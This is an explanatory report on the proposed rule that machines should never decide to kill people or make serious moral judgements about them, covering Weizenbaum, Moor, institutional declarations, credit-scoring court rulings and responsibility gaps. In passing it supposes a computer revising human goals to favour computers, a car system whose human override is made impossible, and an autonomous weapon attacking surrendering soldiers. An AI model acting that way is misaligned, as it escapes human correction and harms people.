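# Should machines be barred from killing people or making serious moral judgements about them?

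## The rule and where it came from

Many people believe that humans should keep making some decisions about people, however good machines become at making them. In its strict form, this view holds that machines should never decide to end a human life and should never make moral judgements about people, except trivial ones. In this report, "the rule" means the whole proposal, "the lethal clause" means the part about killing, and "the judgement clause" means the part about moral judgements.

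The rule's lethal clause forbids a drone from picking out a man on a road and firing with no operator approving the shot. Its judgement clause forbids a benefits program from classing a claimant as dishonest and stopping her payments before any official has looked at the file. Software that mutes a player for swearing in an online game also makes a kind of moral judgement, but few people would worry about it, and the rule allows it. The rule also allows a program to advise, for example by flagging a suspicious claim or identifying a vehicle on the road, as long as a person then decides.

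Versions of the rule appear in a computer scientist's 1976 book, in documents from a university and a United Nations agency, and in a papal encyclical (a formal letter of church teaching) from May 2026. There is no official text, and the versions differ in what they forbid and how firmly they forbid it.

A few terms recur in the debate. A serious judgement is any non-trivial judgement about a person, though people disagree about what makes a judgement non-trivial. An automated decision is an outcome for a person that a system produces without a human considering that person's case. Human review means that a person with the power to change a system's output examines it, before or after it takes effect. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

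### Judges, psychiatrists and computers

The first full dispute over a rule of this kind was about courtrooms and clinics. It started with Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who wrote a program called ELIZA in the mid-1960s. ELIZA held typed conversations by finding keywords in what the user wrote and rearranging the sentence into a reply. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist who mostly answers with questions. Weizenbaum explained openly how simple the method was, but people confided in the program anyway. The article *The Limits of Computation* quotes him recalling that he was startled by how quickly and deeply users became emotionally involved.

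In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but "they ought not be given such tasks". He granted that a machine might sometimes reach the "correct" decision, but objected that it would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He called it "a monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer.

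Weizenbaum argued that any intelligence a computer has, however acquired, is alien to human concerns. In his view, a decision about a defendant or a patient needs grounds that come from within those concerns, so a computer's grounds are wrong for the purpose even when it gives the same answer as a good judge. The argument relies on a contrast between judgement and calculation. Weizenbaum drew on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who had written that government policy-makers "did not judge; they calculated".

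He also worried about blame. In a 1972 text, partly reproduced in *The Limits of Computation*, he complained that "no human is any longer responsible" for the machine's output, and that this leaves nobody with a basis for challenging it. Writers now call this kind of problem a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, replied to the book three years later in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He first defended the idea that computers make decisions at all, then argued that how well they make them is a matter for evidence. The AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that machines would soon handle the same range of problems as the human mind, while the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought further significant progress extremely unlikely. Moor answered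 both sides that nobody yet knew how well computers could do most kinds of intellectual work.

That position needs some way of measuring competence, and Moor offered two kinds of evidence: the record of past decisions and the justifications the decision-maker can give. When standards are clear, the record is nearly all the evidence needed. A bettor who routinely picks winning horses doesn't need a theory. Justifications count for more when standards are too fuzzy for anyone to readily sort decisions into correct and incorrect. It may be impossible to count a professor's "incorrect" grades, for example, but one can ask for the reasons behind each grade. Moor's example of a machine facing this sort of test was MYCIN, a program with more than 200 rules that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain to a physician how it reached its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts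 found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

Judging and psychiatry are both fuzzy in this sense, so Moor proposed looking at the reasons a machine could give. He allowed that a computer might never back its rulings with detailed precedents or a superb theory of justice, but he saw nothing that made it impossible. Weizenbaum had also pictured the computer as an outsider to human life. Moor replied that outsiders often lack information but can still be competent, and a computer that never catches an infection may be very good at treating one. He also pointed out that "bases" could mean the machine's internal workings or the reasons it offers, and that Weizenbaum had not shown, for either meaning, that people must always refuse to accept a machine's bases.

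Moor has the stronger argument about "always and necessarily", because Weizenbaum gave little support for that necessity beyond the alienness of machines. But Moor treats the judge's job as producing good decisions with good reasons attached, which is roughly the view Weizenbaum rejected. A person can recite an excellent justification for a prison sentence without having cared about any of it. Many defenders of the rule want a judge to have moral competence, the ability to recognise what matters morally in a situation and to act on it for that reason. A good record and a fluent justification are some evidence of that ability, but not proof. On Weizenbaum's view, a judge's lack of it should bother a defendant even if the sentence is fair, and Moor's method has no obvious place for that complaint.

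Moor was wary of handing decisions to computers, though. He thought "the computer says so" should carry no weight until someone had rigorously tested the computer's competence. He imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when it had only identified the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. The people using a computer directly could fool themselves too, and he pointed out that computers already played a part in decisions about launching missiles. One form of this credulity is now called automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

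### Three dubious maxims and a limit

Machines should not necessarily do everything they are competent to do. Moor accepted this and looked for a defensible general prohibition. He tried three, called each a "dubious maxim", and found a counterexample to each.

The mildest of them is "Computers should never make any decisions which humans want to make." People enjoy running their own lives, and a computer that decided which shoe someone should put on first would be a meaningless intrusion. Moor gives a medical counterexample. If people wanted to keep certain medical decisions for themselves, but a computer's diagnoses and treatments would save many more lives and prevent much suffering, there would be a powerful moral argument for letting the computer decide.

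Next he considered the maxim "Computers should never make any decisions which humans can make more competently." Nobody wants an inferior machine making life-or-death medical choices. But some work is so boring, time-consuming or dangerous that it might be right to accept a somewhat worse decision-maker to spare people from doing it. He mentioned certain factory jobs and prolonged space travel.

The maxim he thought most reasonable was "Computers should never make any decisions which humans cannot override." Many science fiction stories seem to support it. He challenged it with a thought experiment about cars. If computers drove with far fewer deaths and injuries than people do, and the accident rate soared whenever people overrode them, it would be better to make overriding practically impossible.

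Moor drew an instrumental view from these cases. He held that, for each situation, we should find out whether a computer decision-maker would serve our goals and values better than a human one, and choose accordingly.

One good exception disproves a "never", so Moor's counterexamples succeed. None of them, however, involves a machine judging anybody's conduct or character. Medicine, factory work and driving have results that people can at least partly count, such as deaths, injuries and hours of drudgery. Sentencing has no comparable measure, which is why it counts as fuzzy on Moor's own account. The examples therefore weaken the judgement clause less than they weaken a blanket ban on machines controlling important things. They bear only indirectly on the lethal clause, because a medical computer or a car may kill by mistake, but neither is used to decide that a particular person should die.

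Moor did accept one permanent prohibition, that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or their order of priority. He meant goals and values such as promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and searching for truth. People use these to assess every other decision, and by definition there is nothing more basic to assess them against. A computer free to revise them might promote the welfare of computers at the expense of human welfare.

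Moor admitted that this limit would not restrict computers very much, since people rarely change their basic values. It is certainly much weaker than the rule, because it would let a machine sentence offenders, provided the machine served human ends and somebody had shown that it did the job well. He even accepted that computers might one day make the major decisions about running society, and make them better than humans would. But he thought people could never give up responsibility. Because one cannot sue a computer, he said, people have to keep asking how competent it is, how anyone has demonstrated that competence, and why it is better than a human in this particular job. He feared that economic pressure would stop them asking.

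Almost half a century later, Deborah Johnson, an ethicist of technology at the University of Virginia, returned to the paper in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025). She argues that his limit is impossible to keep because of the nature of values and how they intertwine with computer decision making. On that view, people cannot separate out the value choices to keep for themselves and leave the rest to machines.

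Moor's own medical case can illustrate the difficulty. Suppose one treatment offers a patient a longer life and another offers less pain. Preserving life and reducing suffering are both on Moor's list of basic values, and he reserved the priority between them for humans. Yet the computer cannot pick a treatment without weighing one against the other. A defender of Moor can answer that programmers set the weighting beforehand, so the machine merely applies a human choice. That answer is fair when somebody actually chose the weighting and wrote it down, but it is much weaker when a system learns the weighting from past cases and perhaps nobody could state it. If Johnson is right, Moor's limit forbids a great many of the machine decisions he wanted to allow if it is read strictly, and almost nothing if it is read loosely enough to cover only a computer that openly announces new ultimate goals.

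### What the later versions forbid

Recent statements of the rule come mostly from institutions. They agree about killing, and some cover nothing else. Technology leaders who signed a 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, already a subject of United Nations talks, agreed that the decision to kill a person "should never be delegated to a machine". The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) reprints the text. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes a similar line from Pope Francis in 2024: "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". Neither sentence includes an exception or mentions judgements short of killing.

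The Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) covers both parts of the rule but is stricter about killing. A team of academics wrote it after a public consultation in which, according to the university, more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders took part. The Declaration allows no exceptions on killing: "The decision to kill must always be made by human beings". For other decisions that affect a person's life, quality of life or reputation, it requires a human to make the final choice, freely and with the relevant information, but only "where time and circumstance permit".

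That condition could allow many exceptions. An agency with far more claims than caseworkers might argue that circumstances never permit. The drafters seem to have expected machines to make some of these decisions, because they also set out how machines should do so. People should know when an AI system has made a decision affecting them. Its users, or the people who bear the consequences, must be able to understand the justification, which should take the same form we would demand of a human. That last requirement would have been familiar to Moor.

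The Declaration says that only human beings can bear responsibility for decisions that stem from an AI system's recommendations. It also says that when a system has proved reliable, and people have used it as intended, it is not reasonable to blame those who developed or used it for the harm it does. Together, these provisions leave nobody to blame for some harms, which comes very close to a responsibility gap. For killing, the Declaration tries to close this gap by adding that responsibility for the decision must never pass to an AI system.

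UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It includes the sentence "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". "Life and death decisions" covers more than killing, and could plausibly include a hospital's choice of who gets the last intensive-care bed. "As a rule" allows exceptions, which the text does not list. The same paragraph allows that people may sometimes cede control in limited contexts because a system works well, provided the choice to cede it remains theirs.

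The institutions also disagree about which other decisions are grave enough to need a human, and none of them uses the phrase "serious moral judgement". The main test in the Université de Montréal text is a decision's effect on a person, so it covers decisions with no moral content, such as scheduling an operation. Its separate privacy principle is closer to the judgement clause. It protects people's intimate thoughts and emotions from harmful uses of AI, "especially uses that impose moral judgments on people or their lifestyle choices".

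UNESCO's position depends mainly on whether the result can be undone. Where the impact is "irreversible or difficult to reverse", or where life and death may be at stake, "final human determination should apply". It also rejects the use of AI for social scoring, the practice of rating people on their general behaviour. A social score is as clear an example as any of a machine making a serious judgement about a person, so here UNESCO comes close to the judgement clause. For decisions that affect rights and freedoms more generally, it asks only that people be able to put their case to a staff member who can review and correct the outcome, which still allows a machine to decide first.

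The most recent major version of the rule came out on 25 May 2026, in Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). He wrote that "it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems", and stated no exception. He also required that lethal force remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". The phrase resembles "meaningful human control", a common demand in debates about weapons, which means that humans should understand and influence a system enough to answer for what it does.

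The encyclical warns against automating everyday judgements about people but does not flatly ban it. Leo XIV is troubled that decisions about employment, credit, public services and reputation may pass entirely to automated systems, which have no mercy and no hope that people can change. He objects to letting an algorithm select "who is worthy or not" when nobody bears responsibility for the judgement, and to systems that exclude people without appeal. Those objections might not apply to a machine's decision about a loan applicant if somebody took responsibility for it and the applicant could contest it. He also denies that any technical tool is neutral, since what it measures, ignores and optimises already reflects priorities. This is close to Johnson's objection to Moor.

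The Pope's reason for banning machines from making lethal or irreversible decisions applies to other decisions too. "Moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation", he writes, because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person. Weizenbaum drew the same contrast fifty years earlier. This reasoning applies as much to a moral judgement about a job applicant as to one about an enemy soldier. To limit the ban as he does, the Pope needs a further premise about the stakes, for example that a mistake is tolerable if an appeal can fix it but intolerable if nobody can put it right. He may have set this limit because the passage is about weapons. USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), from the US bishops' conference, also focuses on war and describes moral judgement there as an exclusively human domain. In a speech presenting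 the encyclical, however, Leo XIV (2026) named autonomous weapons alongside algorithms that block access to healthcare and employment, as parts of the same problem.

The absence of an exception matters most for a country under attack. David Scheffer, a former US ambassador-at-large for war crimes issues, welcomed the encyclical in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*. He also pointed to Ukraine, which has made great progress in using AI with autonomous weapons to defend itself legitimately against Russia. Leo XIV accepts self-defence in the strict sense, but his wording bars even a country with a just cause from leaving the decision to kill to a machine. A commander with seconds to respond would want the Montréal condition about time and circumstance, but its drafters applied it to judgements and not to killing. Of these texts, only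 UNESCO's leaves room for an exception, in the words "as a rule".

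## Who decides when a machine decides

Every version of the rule forbids machines from deciding something, so anyone applying it needs to know when a machine has decided. Moor opened his 1979 paper with this problem because one possible answer to the question in its title was that computers don't make decisions at all. He distinguished two senses of "making a decision". The narrow sense covers only arriving at a course of action, as people do when they pick a card during a card trick. The broad sense also includes the work that leads up to the choice, such as finding out what the options are and weighing them.

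Moor thought some computers made decisions in the broad sense, not just in the narrow sense in which a coin toss can settle a matter. His example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead and graded each position it might reach with a formula whose terms stood for features of the board. By playing many games, sometimes against itself, it learned how much weight to give each feature, and it eventually beat a champion. A person could choose moves with the same formula, only more slowly, so Moor saw no reason to say that the person would be deciding and the program would not. He didn't think deciding had to be conscious either, since drivers make complex decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

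Moor also distinguished the ability to decide from the power to decide. Many people may be able to make presidential decisions, but only one person at a time has the authority to make them. He used this distinction to answer the objection that computers never decide anything because people merely use them to decide. Voters use a president to make decisions, he replied, and the president is still a decision-maker. People can hand power to a computer in the same way, and he warned that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control".

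### A score of 590

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan. A credit bureau gives her a score of 590, the bank refuses everyone below 600, and a minute later she receives a refusal.

*SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the German credit bureau SCHUFA sorts its data on a person into types, including past payment defaults, recent credit applications, the amount of credit in use and the length of the credit history. It then compares the person's data with groups of people who had a similar profile in the past, and calculates the probability that this person will pay. If the bureau in our example works the same way, 590 mainly reflects how other people behaved.

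The bank's managers chose the cut-off of 600, perhaps after looking at how often borrowers default at each score. When the woman applies, the bank's software compares her score with the cut-off and sends the letter.

In Moor's narrow sense, the decision happens in that last comparison, which a pocket calculator could make, because it fixes what the bank will do. The broad sense also includes the bureau's assessment of the applicant and the bank's choice of a standard, which it made before she applied. No single person or program did all of this. The bank has the power to refuse her, but it relies mostly on the bureau's model to tell her apart from other applicants.

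She would have got the loan with a score of 610 or a cut-off of 580. Lowering the cut-off would also have let in everybody else who scored between 580 and 600, whereas raising her score would have affected only her. The managers set the policy, and the scoring system decided her case under it.

The managers may have had good reasons for their policy. Suppose nine out of ten people who score 590 would repay. The bank could still sensibly refuse all ten if one default costs it more than the other nine loans earn. The managers can defend that as a judgement about lending, but neither they nor anybody else has judged whether this woman would repay. Her refusal is therefore an automated decision, even though people chose the rule that produced it.

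### Did a human decide after all?

Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, raised a difficulty for rules of this kind in an interview for *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017). One of the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 guidelines for AI, is that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. Greene said "it's not clear what it would mean to violate that rule". People build and deploy AI systems, so in some sense a human has delegated every decision such a system makes. For example, nobody operating a walking robot chooses the angle of each step, but somebody was comfortable with the robot choosing it.

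Greene was criticising a principle that permits any delegation a human has chosen. The rule that machines must not kill or judge people forbids certain delegations, so a human breaks it by handing over one of the forbidden decisions. But his point still gives a defence to anyone accused of breaking the rule. The bank can say that its managers decided the woman's application when they chose 600. An army can say that its officers decided whom to kill when they approved a weapon's settings. If that defence always works, no machine ever decides anything, so the rule forbids nothing.

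Defenders of the rule can block this argument by requiring a human to decide each case as well as the policy. The problem is that many human officials don't decide cases either. A clerk with orders to refuse everyone who scores below 600 adds nothing to what the software does. When a legislature fixes a mandatory sentence, the judge who imposes it may have very little left to decide. So the rule has to require that the human have some discretion.

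The more a policy leaves open, the more remains to be decided in each case. Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, discusses the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed for military robots. It checks each proposed attack against stored constraints from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks attacks that violate them. Sharkey points out that the robot would have no choice about its actions, because the programmers and users who set the constraints would effectively have chosen for it, which seems to support Greene.

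But such a system might have to follow a rule like the one in the Kosovo rules of engagement, which allowed minimum force against someone who unlawfully "commits or is about to commit an act which endangers life", if nothing else could prevent the act. Sharkey, drawing on a critique by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, observes that following this rule requires considerable interpretation and an understanding of people's intentions. An officer who approves the rule has not yet decided whether a particular man reaching into his coat is about to kill somebody. If a machine settles that question, it has decided his case in Moor's broad sense, however carefully humans wrote the policy.

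Greene also worried about machines that can behave in flexible, open-ended ways, asking "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" A manager who tells an employee to fix a problem assumes, without saying so, that he won't murder anyone or spend all the company's money on it. A bank that buys a credit score has delegated the calculation of one number, but a bank that lets a program handle the whole application may also have delegated the question of whether a customer's excuse for a missed payment is honest, without any manager noticing that this was a decision. Greene thought the spirit of the Asilomar principle was that a person either makes each decision or specifically delegates it. On that reading, people could violate it quite easily by letting a system make decisions that nobody had specifically delegated.

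### When a score is the decision

A bank might agree that a human must decide each case, and say that its loan officer does so using the score as advice, which the rule allows. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the limits of this defence when it ruled on SCHUFA's scores in December 2023.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but it called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It also said it only supplied information, and that its business partners made the decisions about contracts.

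Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, prohibits certain automated decisions unless an exception applies. The court held that it covers a case when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. On the third condition, the court relied on a finding by the German court that had referred the case, which was that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The court concluded that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself a decision.

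The court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would in practice be unable to get the explanation she had a right to. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, because it would not have decided anything, and the bank could not explain it, because it generally doesn't have the information.

This ruling greatly narrows the exemption for advice. A bank that follows a score almost every time can't turn the score into advice by having an employee sign the letter. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has applied the same test to the automated profiling of people in general.

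But the test oddly makes the bureau's legal position depend on what its customers do with the score. The same 590 counts as a prohibited decision if one bank follows it, but may not if another bank treats it as one fact among many. A high rate of agreement is also imperfect evidence that a lender relies on the score. A careful loan officer who studied every file might agree with a good score 95% of the time for reasons of her own. To find out whether the score decided a case, one would have to know whether she would have approved the same file with a score of 610. If so, her study of the file made no difference.

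An applicant can hardly prove any of this from outside the bank. According to Beata Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), a guest article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, banks used to refer rejected customers to SCHUFA, which replied that it had only supplied a probability and that the bank had decided.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with the problem in four judgments on 21 October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them. SCHUFA had sent the claimant a letter listing the scores it had given companies over twelve months. The probabilities it gave one bank that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter didn't explain the difference. The court held that calculating a score is already a decision, even before the bureau sends it to anyone. Whether that decision significantly affects a person still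 depends on whether a company relies on it. But the claimant now has to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at about the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on that. Pointing out that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves isn't enough, because the duty doesn't show how much weight they give the score in practice.

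SCHUFA formally won, because the judges set aside the rulings against it and sent the cases back to a lower court in Dresden. That court had considered it irrelevant whether the scores had affected the claimants. Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects that people can examine the calculation only after they have been refused a loan or a flat because of it.

### The responsibility gap

These courts were assigning legal duties, and someone can have a duty to explain a decision without being to blame for it. Moor held that computers are causally responsible for their decisions but not morally or legally responsible. If he is right, it is unclear who should answer for a bad result when a machine really decides someone's case.

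Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave this problem its name. He argued that the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what happens when it works as its manual describes, but not when it explodes or fails to stop when he brakes, because he then doesn't have enough control over it. Control depends on being able to predict what the machine will do. Machines that learn change their own behaviour after leaving the factory, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can in principle predict it. Matthias concluded that nobody can fairly hold either of them morally responsible for what such a machine does. Society must either give up these machines, which he thought "not a realistic option", or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

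The weak point in Matthias's argument is the step from prediction to responsibility. A bank can't predict how a learning system will treat a particular applicant, but it can predict that the system will wrongly refuse some people, and it can measure roughly how many. We blame someone who stores explosives in a block of flats for taking the risk, even though he can't predict when they will explode. The argument works best for kinds of harm that nobody could have foreseen, which are only some of the harms that learning machines cause.

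Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender, and asked whom we could hold responsible. If the programmers warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less its programmers control its choices. The officer who sent it out didn't choose the target, and Sparrow thought it unfair to blame him if the weapon really chooses for itself. Punishing the weapon means nothing if it can't suffer. Sparrow also held that someone must be justly responsible for the deaths a war causes, so he concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

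This is one of the clearest arguments for the lethal clause, because it explains why it matters that no human decides, even when the weapon rarely makes mistakes. But it gives a reason to ban the weapon only if no human can fairly be held responsible for the weapon's choices.

Deborah Johnson, who criticized Moor much later, believed that some human always can. In *Computer systems* (2006), she argued that computers are not moral agents because they lack the kind of mental states that lead to action, in particular intentions that arise from freedom. She held that they have purposes only because people design and use them for particular ends. Tollon explains in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* that, on her account, the purposes of the designer, the system and the user are all at work whenever a computer acts, and the system's purposes come entirely from the other two. A traffic light and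 a traffic officer perform the same task, but only the officer can be praised or blamed for it.

A landmine is a useful test of this view. It may kill a farmer twenty years after the war, when the soldier who buried it is dead and nobody alive meant to harm the farmer. We still hold the people who made and laid the mine responsible. So a human can be responsible for a killing without having chosen the victim or been there when it happened. But a landmine doesn't learn. It explodes when someone steps on it, as described in its manual, so Matthias could still blame whoever laid it. He disagrees with this view about whether designers and users still determine what a system does once it has learned from data they haven't examined, and the landmine example can't settle that.

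Peter Königs argued in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) that people who worry about these gaps haven't made clear when one occurs or why we should care if it does. They tend to say that gaps will have bad consequences or that they violate the ethics of war, and he tried to answer both concerns. The question of why we should care is the harder one for defenders of the rule. When lightning kills someone, nobody is to blame, and we respond with lightning rods and insurance. A defender has to explain why a death caused by a machine calls for more than that. One reason is that somebody chose to build the machine and somebody profits from it, so the victim's family can reasonably expect an answer from a person. That would justify requiring a person or company to accept responsibility in advance, but it is a weaker reason for forbidding the machine to decide.

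John Danaher, a legal scholar at the University of Galway, went further and argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) he considered choices in which every option wrongs somebody, as when two patients need the only available bed. Whoever makes the choice may feel guilty even if they choose as well as anyone could. Handing some of these choices to a machine could spare people that guilt, though Danaher recognised that this has drawbacks too. His argument directly opposes the rule, because many of the decisions that its defenders want to keep for humans are of this kind. However, the argument is much more attractive for the doctor than for the family of the patient who loses the bed. The family may want somebody to have felt how serious the decision was, and they lose that if a machine decides instead of the doctor.

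### Agents, committees and companies

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, have restarted the argument about responsibility. *The AI Criminal Mastermind (2026)* traces responsibility gaps to a lack of control, and finds that no user, developer, deployer or third party has complete control over an agent's autonomous behaviour. The agent may be responding to the developer's instructions, the user's request, text it wrote earlier and messages from other agents, all at once. But complete control is a very demanding standard. Employers don't have it over their staff, yet they still answer for much of what their staff do.

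*Agency and Architectural Limits (2026)* disagrees and calls the gap a "mirage". It argues that people see a gap only because they assign some of the responsibility to the machine. On its account, a system that can't respond to norms can't be responsible, so humans bear all of the responsibility. Designers are responsible for the system's architecture, deployers for the setting where they use it, and operators for checking its output.

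That deals with the machine's share, but it doesn't show that the human shares add up to responsibility for the harm. Suppose the designers built a credit model with care, the bank used it for its intended purpose, and the loan officer made every check her job required, but the model still ruined an honest applicant. We could call the result an accident, since everyone did their duty, but then nobody is to blame for it and the responsibility gap remains.

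Groups of humans produce gaps of this kind even without machines. *Higher-Order Responsibility (2025)* belongs to a branch of formal research on outcomes for which no individual is responsible, and much of that research studies committees. Suppose three loan officers must approve an applicant if she has both a sufficient income and a clean payment history. The first thinks she has both, the second doubts her history, and the third doubts her income. If they vote on each question separately, each passes by two votes to one and she gets the loan, even though two of the three officers believe she should not have it. If she defaults, it is unclear which of them is responsible. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proved that a procedure of roughly this type can avoid both gaps and "fragmentation", where people answer just for separate pieces of the outcome, only if a single member dictates the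 result.

So anyone who objects to machines only because they create gaps in responsibility has an equally good objection to many committees. The objection could still apply more strongly to machines. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood (2025)* warns that with autonomous agents, responsibility may become so diffuse that it loses its force. One of its examples is close to a machine making serious moral judgements about people. People might get into the habit of trusting a particular AI to settle a certain kind of dispute, and the habit could outlast the AI's owner. The AI would then go on judging people without an owner, whereas a committee has living members whom someone can question.

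Matthias himself now puts more emphasis on power. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". On this view, the responsible people are often easy to name but hard to hold accountable.

### Blame without control

When powerful companies escape blame, it may fall on someone with much less control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argued that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system often takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

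Two of Elish's cases are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, but an indicator led the operators to think it had closed. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot switched off, leaving a confused crew to fly by hand. The operators and pilots made serious mistakes, and public accounts concentrated on those mistakes more than on the design that had led to them. Elish worked from case histories, so her research shows how this happens but not how often.

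Her finding is a problem for the rule, because the simplest way to comply is to put a person next to the machine. A loan officer who sees a score of 590 on her screen, has two minutes for each file and must justify every exception to her manager formally makes the decision. If she refuses the loan and the refusal turns out to be unlawful, the bank has closed the responsibility gap by blaming someone who could hardly have done anything else.

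In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for real control. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. The second, "tracing", requires that its actions can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or using it who understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for it.

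Suppose the woman scored 590 because a thief had borrowed money in her name. The bank wants to avoid lending to people who won't repay, which gives it no reason to refuse her. A system that can't take the theft into account fails the tracking condition. The arrangement in the CJEU case comes close to failing the tracing condition. SCHUFA knew how it calculated the score and the lender knew what it would do with it, but probably nobody at either company understood the whole decision and accepted responsibility for it.

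Neither condition requires a human to decide each case. A weapon could select its own targets and still be under meaningful human control, if it reliably responded to the reasons its commanders ought to have and if one of those commanders understood it well enough to answer for it. The lethal clause would still forbid that weapon. Leo XIV asked for responsible human control over lethal force, but he also went further and ruled out entrusting lethal decisions to machines. Someone who accepts only the demand for control has no objection in principle to a machine that kills, provided it meets both conditions. Conversely, nobody has meaningful control when the clerk follows the cut-off without understanding the score, even though a human handles every case.

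## Arguments from dignity and moral understanding

A machine could meet both conditions for control and still break the rule. Defenders of the rule therefore need an objection that holds even when a person can answer for what the machine does. They have looked for one in what machines fail to understand, and in what people owe each other when they judge or kill.

### Jobs that need moral competence

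Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, makes the most practical of these arguments. She says people should keep robots out of jobs that demand moral competence, including some that look harmless. A robot teacher has to decide which behaviour to punish, and a robot bartender whom to stop serving. Robots lack moral competence and, in her view, are unlikely to gain it soon, so it is irresponsible to give them jobs that require it. She prefers keeping robots out of these jobs to trying to build "ethical" robots, though she grants that the attempt may teach us something about ethics.

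By 2017, when Sharkey was writing, researchers had built several machines that they called ethical. Winfield and colleagues built a robot that could block another robot, standing in for a human, from rolling into a hole. When two of these stand-ins headed for the hole at once, the robot sometimes switched back and forth between them, because nobody had programmed it to prefer one. Susan and Michael Anderson built a program that learned from past cases when a health worker should challenge a patient who refuses treatment. Riedl and Harrison rewarded a program for following the order of events in crowdsourced stories about a trip to the pharmacy, and it learned to get the medicine honestly instead of stealing it. Sharkey thought "safety" described Winfield's robot better than "ethics" did, and she pointed out that each system worked only in one narrow setting.

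She compared them with a list of what moral competence requires, drawn up by a researcher named Malle. The list includes a moral vocabulary, a system of norms, moral thought and feeling, the ability to decide and act, and the ability to explain oneself to others. She found no artificial system that came anywhere close to meeting these requirements.

Parts of that finding are now out of date. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, grants that some existing AI systems can use even moral concepts accurately and appropriately. Current language models can discuss blame, fairness or forgiveness in almost any situation described to them, and can give reasons for their verdicts. Malle had proposed letting a robot browse novels, conversations and films and then correcting its inferences, and developers built these models in a rather similar way. Sharkey knew of such proposals, but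 in 2017 she found very few attempts to carry them out.

Her argument holds up better for robots that have to interpret a live situation themselves. Someone who gives a language model a written account of a playground fight has already picked out the facts that matter. A robot teacher would have to notice without help that the boy who threw the first punch had been cornered. But this is also an ability that engineers may eventually give robots.

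It is harder to give a machine feelings, or even to test whether it has them. Sharkey draws on Patricia Churchland's view that human morality grew out of the way mammals care for their young and suffer when their young are in danger. A machine with no living body feels no pain, so it has no concern for itself to extend to others. Malle thought emotion less important. He suggested that a robot could recognise violations of norms without it, and would need less empathy than we do because it would have no selfish impulses to restrain.

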